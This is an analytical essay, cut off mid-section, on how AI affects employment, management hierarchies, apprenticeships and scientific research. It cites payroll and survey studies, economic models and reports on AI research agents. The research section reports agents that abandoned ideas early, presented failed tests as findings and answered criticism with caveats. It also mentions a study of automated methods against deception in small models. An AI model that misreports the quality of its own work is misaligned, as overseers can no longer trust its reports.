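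Employment also fell in a few skilled occupations, most clearly among translators and graphic designers, whose tasks closely match what generative AI does. The survey counts only employees, so a designer who goes freelance looks like a lost job. Levanon therefore treats these two declines as upper limits on the actual job losses.

Levanon then checked whether exposure scores had predicted any of this. If high exposure led to job losses, exposure and growth should have a clearly negative correlation. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, one widely used score had a correlation of +0.28 with growth, and the other, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly rely on, had one of +0.05. Levanon concludes that "the rulers are broken", and that studies which use these scores and find no effect may have shown only that the scores don't work.

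That is a bit too strong, because with 29 groups a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to +0.6 for the first correlation and −0.3 to +0.4 for the second. The data rule out a strong negative relationship but not a modest one, and the positive correlations could be due to chance. Still, a measure that rates lawyers and managers among the most exposed would have been a poor guide to who lost work by 2025.

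### Codifiable work

Levanon thinks codifiability predicts job losses better. Work is codifiable if a set procedure is enough to specify, produce and check its output. In his account, losses depend on how much of a job remains once AI does the tasks it can. Little remains of a record clerk's job, but a manager still has to make decisions, persuade people and take responsibility for the result. Scores built from lists of tasks leave out responsibility because it belongs to the position and isn't a task.

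Work can be codifiable without being simple or routine. Translation takes years to learn, but a client can specify the text and have the result checked without keeping the translator's full role. Computing jobs show the same split. Employment fell among programmers who write code to someone else's specification, web developers and software testers, while it grew by about 2% a year among software developers and about 17% a year among data scientists. A general hiring slump would not obviously have affected such similar occupations so differently. Offshoring might have, and employers simply retitled some "programmers" as "developers".

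Levanon seems to have judged which jobs were codifiable after seeing which ones shrank, which weakens his explanation. Secretarial employment, for instance, went from shrinking 2.5% a year to growing 0.9%. He suggests that earlier office software had already taken over the codifiable part of secretaries' work, but admits that he came up with this afterwards. A better test is his prediction that jobs for claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists, all still growing or roughly flat, will start declining within two to three years. If they keep growing, codifiability explains less than he thinks.

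His figures cover only about 46% of US employment. The method only works for occupations spread over several industries, so it leaves out most of health care and education, including most doctors, nurses and teachers. The survey also pools three years of answers, so "2023–25" contains little from 2025 and nothing from 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics itself advises caution in comparing one year with another.

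Levanon calls his estimates a floor, because AI adoption sped up after most of the data were collected. He's probably right about the timing, but other errors could make the estimates too high. Firms that hired too many office workers during the pandemic would have cut back with or without AI, and adjusting for industry doesn't remove that effect from the estimates.

### How both studies can be right

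Levanon finds growing professions, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find shrinking opportunities for beginners in many of the same fields. Both can be true because beginners are a small part of any profession. Suppose 8% of a profession's members are aged 22 to 25, and their number falls by 11% while everyone else's rises by 10%. Total employment then grows by about 8% (0.08 × 0.89 + 0.92 × 1.10 ≈ 1.08), even though the profession has become harder to enter. The federal survey would show only the growth because it doesn't record age.

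The studies also agree that exposure scores are only weakly related to total employment. In the ADP records, the gap appears only when the researchers separate workers by age.

Both explanations involve written-down knowledge, but they define it somewhat differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call knowledge codified if schools and textbooks can teach it, which includes law. Levanon asks whether a procedure can produce and check the output, which isn't possible for most of a lawyer's job. The two explanations are compatible if AI is taking over the checkable work that employers used to give to beginners, such as reviewing documents, but not the rest of the profession's work. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, but that pattern is no longer significant after adjusting for education.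 Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend more on practice and mentoring, and that pattern remained significant after the same adjustment.

The findings on customer service are harder to reconcile. Levanon finds the whole occupation shrinking, but SIEPR reports that employment of older customer service workers held steady or grew at the ADP firms. The ADP sample consists mostly of large, surviving companies, where employment has grown faster than it has nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients are still not typical. Experienced workers may be less safe than the payroll study suggests, at least in the most codifiable jobs.

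### What the loss of senior jobs would look like

If firms began to displace senior professionals, it should appear first in payroll records. Workers over 35 in exposed occupations would leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than workers of similar age in less exposed ones, and their employment would then fall behind. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates the study's main results every month, so a large change could be visible quickly.

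An employment gap among older workers wouldn't by itself prove that they are being displaced. Someone who wasn't hired at 23 in 2023 is missing from the 26-to-30 group in 2026 and will later be missing from the next age group. The shortage of beginners will therefore move up through the age groups even if no experienced worker loses a job. A rise in departures among experienced workers would distinguish displacement from this delayed effect.

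Employment records already show a few faint signs of an effect. In newer data on how people use Claude, a one standard deviation increase in automation is also associated with 1.8 points slower employment growth at ages 35 to 40, about a fifth of the figure for the youngest workers. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly at all ages in jobs exposed to AI. Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that the bank found workers aged 35 and over were the worst affected by AI layoffs and needed about five weeks longer to find a job.

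Levanon's method would detect the same change later. Employment of lawyers, engineers and managers would grow more slowly and then fall, probably after employment of human resources specialists and underwriters had done the same. Because the survey pools three years, a sharp fall in 2027 would look mild in the first figures to include it. The method would also miss a firm that replaced expensive senior staff with the same number of cheaper juniors who use AI. Neither source would show much about the partners who own a law firm, since they are usually not its employees.

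### Layoff announcements

Layoff announcements are more visible than payroll statistics, but they are worse evidence. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the firm counted 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's real effect on work can hardly have changed that much in six months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and companies change the reasons they give.

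The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of these cuts, about a fifth, up sharply from a year earlier.

Goldman Sachs keeps a similar count. Its economists found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two counts probably overlap a lot, so adding them would count many layoffs twice. For comparison, 181,000 Americans made a first claim for unemployment benefits in a single week in late November 2026, which Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports was the lowest number since 1969.

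Both counts miss most of what the payroll study found, because companies don't announce it when they stop recruiting graduates or let a team shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the monthly average of Goldman's layoff count. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it is meant to include jobs that firms never filled.

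The counts also include cuts in which AI replaced nobody. The Irish Times (2026), reprinting a Financial Times article, quotes Block's co-founder Jack Dorsey, who cut 4,000 jobs and said that a much smaller team could do more with the company's tools. His explanation describes AI doing the work, but the software company Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs to help pay for its investment in AI. The jobs also aren't always professional ones. In early December Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, singled out Procter & Gamble as a company that had at least hinted at AI when it announced job cuts in November. It plans to shrink the workforce that makes and delivers its products.

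Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2017 study of computerisation mentioned earlier, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence of these firms automating much work. He suspects that many announcements are meant to impress investors. But the newspaper found that fewer than half of the announcements in the past year were followed by a higher share price the next day, and that companies citing AI trailed the Nasdaq by almost 10% over the next 30 trading days. This doesn't refute Frey, since executives may still have hoped to impress investors. It also doesn't show that the cuts were a mistake, because many of the companies sell software, and their shares had already suffered because investors expected AI to hurt them.

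Broader data also show little sign of mass displacement. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. It found no relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. In a later analysis, described by The Irish Times, the lab found that layoffs in media and technology had risen since December 2025, but it could not link them directly to AI. If Levanon is right about exposure scores, the Yale result is weaker evidence than it appears. A test that combines all ages would also barely detect job losses among beginners.

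An OECD survey from December 2026 avoids both problems by directly asking more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the results. Over the previous year, 11% of firms that use AI reduced their staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't. Of the AI users that made cuts, 9% said AI had played a major part and 24% a minor one. When AI played a part, 47% of employers said it had hit inexperienced workers harder, and 9% said the opposite. This matches the payroll study, though the firms reporting greater harm to inexperienced workers make up only 1.7% of all firms that use AI.

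### Forecasts of office job losses

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. SIEPR also reports that he thought unemployment could reach 20%, but it omits "entry-level", which makes his forecast about jobs much broader.

Nothing on that scale has happened yet. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026. In the ADP data, the closest match to entry-level office workers is 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations more exposed to AI, and their employment was down by 11%. Their shortfall relative to other young workers grew by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 50% in about 2033. But AI's scores on professional work have been rising much faster than that, and the bottleneck argument in the last section suggests that demand for workers could hold up for a long time and then fall quickly.

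Goldman Sachs expects the losses to come in a recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, today's few layoffs are a poor guide to how many will come in the next recession. Executives expect much smaller losses. In a February 2026 working paper cited by the Financial Times, those polled in the US and Europe thought AI would reduce their headcount by 0.7% over three years.

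Steady total employment doesn't refute Amodei's forecast for beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and at the end of 2022 about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles. If half of those jobs disappeared, total employment in the sample would fall by less than 3%. For the same reason, losing entry-level jobs could not by itself push unemployment to 20%. AI would also have to displace experienced workers on a large scale.

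## What AI does to managers and company hierarchies

Companies fill many management jobs by promoting junior staff, so a company that hires fewer beginners has fewer people to manage now and fewer candidates for management later. AI could also change what managers do, because they spend much of their time on questions that an AI may be able to answer.

### Managers as a source of answers

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano described the firm as a knowledge hierarchy. Workers deal with the problems they can solve and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, which keeps the most knowledgeable people away from routine work. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of his model with two layers. Suppose each worker takes on one problem a week and can solve a share z of all problems alone. Each of the others costs a manager a share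 h of her week, even if she can't solve it either. The number of workers she can serve, known as her span of control, is then

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

If a question takes a manager a quarter of a week (h = 0.25) and workers solve 60% of problems themselves, the manager's span is 10 workers. If AI helps workers solve 80%, the span is 20, and a company with 1,000 workers needs 50 managers instead of 100.

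The quality of the remaining managers matters more. In this model a team solves every problem that its manager can solve, so a manager who can solve 95% of problems instead of 90% helps a team of 10 workers solve one more problem every two weeks, and a team of 20 solve one more every week. Companies would pay more for the best managers, and the others would be the first to lose their positions. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) similarly describes AI as leverage that turns small advantages in expert judgement into large ones.

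The span may widen less than this, because AI will probably answer the easy questions first. If the remaining questions take twice as long, h rises to 0.5 and the span stays at 10.

### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to the model. Any firm can rent them, and all the agents have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can both do a worker's job and answer questions, while advice-only agents can only answer questions.

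The table shows what two people would earn, in solved problems a week. The figures come from solving the model with the values Ide and Talamàs chose for their charts. With those values, a question takes half a manager's week, and people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve nothing alone to those who can solve everything.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
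|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

With autonomous AI, the most knowledgeable person can supervise a team of agents. She has time to answer two questions a week, and each answer solves one more problem. The agents cost only what they could have produced without her, so she earns the value of two solved problems a week however much the agents know, as long as she knows more.

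The least knowledgeable person does worse with the weaker autonomous agents, because they compete with him for routine work and the best managers switch to supervising them, which leaves him with a less knowledgeable manager. The stronger agents can act as his manager, but half a week of an agent's time costs him half of the 0.85 that it could have produced alone in a week. Advice-only agents can't produce anything alone, so if there are plenty of them, their time is free and he keeps the full 0.85. The most knowledgeable person then loses, because workers with free advice need her less and cost more to hire.

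These numbers match the paper's general results. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while advice-only AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI. People who know about as much as an autonomous AI are always worse off. With the stronger agents in the table, such a person's pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

Whether companies end up with more managers or fewer also depends on how good the AI is. Without AI, managers make up 24% of people in the same example. The weaker autonomous agents raise that share to 47% by moving some workers up into advisory roles, and the stronger ones cut it to 15% or less. Managers' jobs have grown in the US federal survey, as they would with the weaker agents, but they grew almost as fast before the pandemic.

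Ide and Talamàs think their framework can explain why studies of AI at work seem to conflict. In the experiments where AI helped the weakest workers most, it acted as an adviser. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executives rose, as their model predicts for weak autonomous agents. Most real systems fall somewhere between advisers and autonomous agents.

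In the model, top experts gain from AI unless it knows as much as the best human, in which case they lose too. The model assumes there is always more work to do. In an extension where computing power outgrows the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### Pyramid replacement

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to replace the staff of large office-based companies from the bottom up, a process they call pyramid replacement. They imagine a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better, for $10,000 a year. Most companies would at first avoid mass dismissals and hire fewer juniors instead. As the systems improved, companies would stop hiring juniors and hire fewer people one level up. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them a reason to dismiss the remaining juniors and some managers. Later systems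 would take over most other roles, until only the top executives were left. In a few companies, the board might eventually replace them as well.

The argument holds only if AI does each layer's work better without human involvement and competitors force reluctant companies to follow. AI doesn't have to be any good at management in the early stages. If each manager supervises 10 workers, a company that stops employing 500 workers needs 50 fewer managers, unless those managers supervise AI agents instead.

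Drago and Laine caution that regulation, unions, cost and sceptical leaders could slow the process, and that some functions, such as software engineering, may be automated much earlier than others at the same rank. They also note that senior staff in some industries depend on prestige and personal relationships, and that long-term planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. They call the stage in which companies have no human employees their most speculative.

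A freeze on junior hiring can be temporary. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a company that promotes from within. When AI makes staff more productive, the company stops hiring juniors for a while, and its middle ranks become large relative to its junior ranks. In the long run the old ratio of juniors to seniors returns, possibly after several swings. If AI instead helps people learn faster, the ratio can fall for good. For example, a company that needs ten new seniors a year needs 50 juniors if training takes five years, but only 30 if it takes three. It still hires ten juniors a year, so the career path from junior to senior survives.

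### What else managers do

Managers also coach people, settle disputes, persuade other departments to cooperate and check work. Suppose these duties take up a share k of the manager's week for each worker. Her span becomes

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)+k}$$

With k = 0.05, the AI that doubled the span from 10 to 20 raises it only from 6.7 to 10. Even if workers never had another question, the span could not exceed 20. If AI's output needs a lot of checking, k may also rise. This cap on the span is the strongest reason to expect a limit to delayering, the removal of management layers. The limit holds only while there are people to manage, since an AI agent needs checking but no coaching or career discussions.

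Accountability also protects managers' jobs, because owners, customers and courts want a person to answer for decisions, but it may not protect many. One executive can take responsibility for decisions that 20 managers used to make, if she trusts the system that now makes them.

People at the top also have the advantage of deciding which jobs to automate. Drago and Laine say executives would naturally conclude that a company needs only its executives. Middle managers don't have this power, but they have some chance to delay the changes because executives need them to explain how the work is done and to carry the changes out. A board that prefers an AI can still replace the chief executive, unless she controls the board through her shares. In that case, she gains from the savings as an owner. Job security may therefore increase with rank even if AI is equally good at the work at every level.

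### How juniors pay for their training

In many professions beginners do routine work in exchange for training. They usually can't afford to pay for it, and according to Kellogg Insight (2026), which interviewed the economist Luis Rayo, they also can't simply promise to pay later. Employers have reason not to train them for free, since a rival can hire them afterwards. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the cost of training before the associate can leave, but the firm loses it if AI reviews the contracts.

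*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how AI changes employers' incentive to train beginners. AI makes a beginner's work less valuable, but it may make a trained expert more valuable, which gives employers more to gain from training. The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which Garicano and Rayo's later version defines as a fully trained graduate's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (e ≈ 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

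A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid for T years and then earns 1 a year for good. He can leave at any time and earn whatever his skill is worth by then. At a discount rate of r, he stays only if his skill after t years is worth no more than $e^{-r(T-t)}$, so the firm teaches him no faster than that. Meanwhile it keeps what he produces. Its profit, in today's money, is

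$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,e^{-r(T-t)}\,dt = T e^{-rT}$$

This is highest when T = 1/r, or ten years at a discount rate of 10%. The trainee then starts with 1/e, or about 37%, of an expert's skill, so the expert produces e times as much as the trainee.

If AI can do everything that someone with half an expert's skill can do, the firm has no use for anyone below that level. It has to bring trainees up to it at once, which leaves less to teach in exchange for work. Training shrinks to about seven years, but the firm's profit falls by only 6%. If AI reaches 90% of an expert's skill, training lasts about a year and profit falls by 74%. So apprenticeships could survive a lot of progress in AI and then disappear quickly. They would last longer if AI also made experts more productive. For example, if AI has half an expert's original skill and a graduate using it produces 1.5 times what an expert originally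 did, the ratio between the two is 3, which is above e.

Juniors who still have jobs may also learn less because they have less contact with senior people. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study of investment banks by Beane and Anthony, in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved the juniors. This matches the model's prediction that the best managers turn to AI-driven work.

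### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer juniors in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used LinkedIn profiles and almost 200 million job advertisements from 281,111 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms met that definition. Within six quarters of the start of 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms. Their senior employment kept growing faster than at other firms, as it had since 2015.

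The fall began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised such a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon, but they can't test this with their data. Their second comparison is more convincing because it dates each firm's adoption by its first such advertisement. Adopters did not differ significantly from other firms in the two years before adoption. The decline began about two quarters after adoption and reached 8% after two years. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether adopters were simply more sensitive to interest rates, and found no sign of this before 2022.

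Nearly all of the change came from hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the trend at other firms, while the number of juniors leaving also fell, by 1.1. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but they seem to divide it by the average for all firms, which is about 5 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much bigger and average about 30 hires a quarter, about 15 of them junior, so the drop is closer to 27%. The smaller figure also fits the rest of the data better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 after six quarters, or 8% of the 226 juniors at an average adopter.

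The job advertisements contain some evidence on training. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs, though this result is only marginally significant. Tasks that senior staff used to do did not become more common in those advertisements. So far, firms don't seem to be giving juniors harder work to replace the routine work they have lost.

In Sweden, too, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds at firms with high AI exposure fell almost entirely because of reduced hiring, according to ProMarket. Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss staff out of turn, which could explain the pattern there, but US employers also reduced hiring rather than dismissing staff, even though they have much more freedom to dismiss.

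All this fits the first stage of pyramid replacement, as does the payroll study's finding that young people in exposed jobs mostly kept them. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, which end in March 2025, show no sign of the later stages. But a temporary freeze of the kind Friebel and colleagues describe would look the same at this point.

### Wider spans and fewer layers

Companies seem to be giving managers more people to manage. Chronicles of Change's *Unbundle the Manager* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the average number of people each manager oversees has grown about 2.8-fold since 2017. That period began more than five years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the growth. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the federal survey, which shows that the number of managers has grown. If the average had risen that much everywhere, a workforce of constant size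 would need only about a third as many managers. The estimate may cover an unusual group of companies, or many people with "manager" in their title may manage nobody.

In a survey by the technology publisher O'Reilly, 29% of respondents said they had more direct reports and 22% said they had more teams reporting to them. O'Reilly notes that flattening a hierarchy produces these increases, and that they don't show that the manager's role is disappearing.

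It is less clear that AI has made the wider spans manageable. In April, Fortune (2026) cited another Gartner survey, in which 75% of human resources leaders said managers were overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. By the first formula in this section, a manager with 20 workers would be no busier than she used to be with 10 if AI had raised the share of problems that workers solve alone from 60% to 80%. If the company doubled her team without that improvement, answering questions would take twice her working hours. The survey suggests that many companies have removed managers faster than AI has reduced the need for them, though it records opinions and managers may be overwhelmed for other reasons.

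Some companies are cutting management on purpose. In June, Fortune (2026) described one whose layoffs targeted "measurers", a group that included middle management, finance, legal and internal auditing. It kept "builders", such as engineers, and considered "sellers" relatively safe. The company had a record number of vacancies in areas that drive growth, so it was changing its mix of staff more than shrinking. This isn't the order of layoffs that Drago and Laine expect, because middle managers went while engineers of all ranks apparently stayed.

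### AI as the manager

Published trials in which an AI runs a human team are hard to find, but recent experiments test parts of a manager's job. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people recruited online and 21 language models from 7 families played a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. They knew how accurate each worker was likely to be, how much the human would enjoy the project and, in a second experiment, how much was at stake. A manager who considered only accuracy would give the AI every project it did better, including those people most want to do or would learn most from.

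Another experiment, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), studied how people respond to an AI boss. Participants did a task together and believed that an AI manager would judge their performance and give the best player a bonus. The choice was actually random, so the experiment can show whether people think such a manager is competent or fair, but not whether it judges well.

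The largest of these trials reverses the roles. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. The trial covered 680,676 chats in August 2024. The supervisors earned the same for a chat the AI could handle whether they or the AI handled it, and they still dealt with the remaining chats themselves. They became managers of a kind, much like the workers whom weak autonomous agents push into managerial work in Ide and Talamàs's model, though they managed only software. Alibaba gave the system to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended.

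AI can also take over a manager's decisions without replacing the manager. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of health care, finance and management, says that an AI has the role of manager when its output becomes the default instruction that people organise their work around, whatever the official hierarchy. Its interviewees included bank branch managers who work with automated underwriting software, which decides whether to approve a loan. The bank's staff then tell the customer the decision.

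## What AI does to scientists and research

A scientist chooses a question, reads earlier work, forms a hypothesis and tests or proves it. Other people then check the result. If it holds up, she gets credit, which helps her win funding for the next question. By late 2026, AI could do much of the reading and was very good at proofs and at experiments that run on a computer. It was worse at judging whether an answer was good enough, and scientists still needed laboratories.

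### Reading and forming hypotheses

One of AI's first clear uses in research was finding papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician who keeps the list of open problems had missed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced them as solutions to unsolved problems, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake. The search was still useful, because such papers are scattered and often use different terms for the same thing.

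By mid-2026, AI agents could also turn their reading into plausible hypotheses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers were impressed with the agents' literature reviews and noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first ideas. However, the agents used less of their reading in the finished papers, which cited 36 and 16 works, compared with 69 and 52 in the humans' papers on the same questions.

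### Research with and without a score

The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and extra money for computing. They fixed crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But when the original researchers graded the results like conference submissions, the scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

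The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

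Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tested the stronger models that came out that summer.

The same Claude model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study partly from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods that make small AI models less prone to faults such as deception. Benchmarks scored every attempt automatically. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat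 the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, and luck alone raises the top score among that many. The difference in cost is still large. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the processors for their experiments. A human idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

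Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results either. So in both studies the agents had reasonable ideas. In the first, they seemed to lack a sense of whether their evidence was good enough. In the second, they did not need one, because people had chosen benchmarks to measure their results. This resembles Levanon's argument about codifiable work. If that argument is right, AI will replace scientists first where they can specify in advance what counts as success.

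### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

AI companies have good reason to automate AI research, and Anthropic has published figures on its progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so they are a self-assessment. The tasks that Claude leads may also be less important than the rest, in which case its share of the progress would be smaller than its share of the work.

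METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether Anthropic's research had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

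The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks AI research agents do best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

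Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If half of a project goes 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

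Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, draws a stronger conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding. It also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

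### Mathematics

AI's most striking research results are in mathematics, where a proof needs no equipment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, roughly one for every 11 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

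OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing a batch of 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that a sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that the company revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but nobody could have read most of the rest by then, so more of them may contain errors.

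Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results had one in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

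A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish its math results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by the group, which seems to be a misunderstanding.

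If most of the proofs hold up, one model has settled more open problems in a single evaluation than almost any mathematician does in a career. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, because without them nobody can tell what kinds of mathematics it is bad at.

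### Laboratories and trials

AI agents are getting better at the parts of scientific research done on a computer. According to R&D World, Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.1 model scores 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. But in most sciences, somebody also has to grow the cells, run the telescope or wait for the patients to recover, so these scores are weak evidence of how quickly AI can get a new drug to patients.

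Suppose a drug takes three years of design and analysis, then seven years of laboratory work and trials. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the drug would still take seven years. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds and AI raises that to two in ten, a company needs half as many trials for each success, even though each trial takes as long as before. It is hard to find out quickly whether AI can do this, because the evidence comes from the same slow trials.

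AI research has no such wait, because its experiments run in data centres. Anthropic's experience is therefore a poor guide to how fast biology or medicine will speed up.

### Checking becomes the slow part

Suppose AI can produce candidate results at almost no cost, a share q of them is correct, and an expert needs V days to check each one. The expert time needed for each correct result is then

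$$\frac{V}{q}$$

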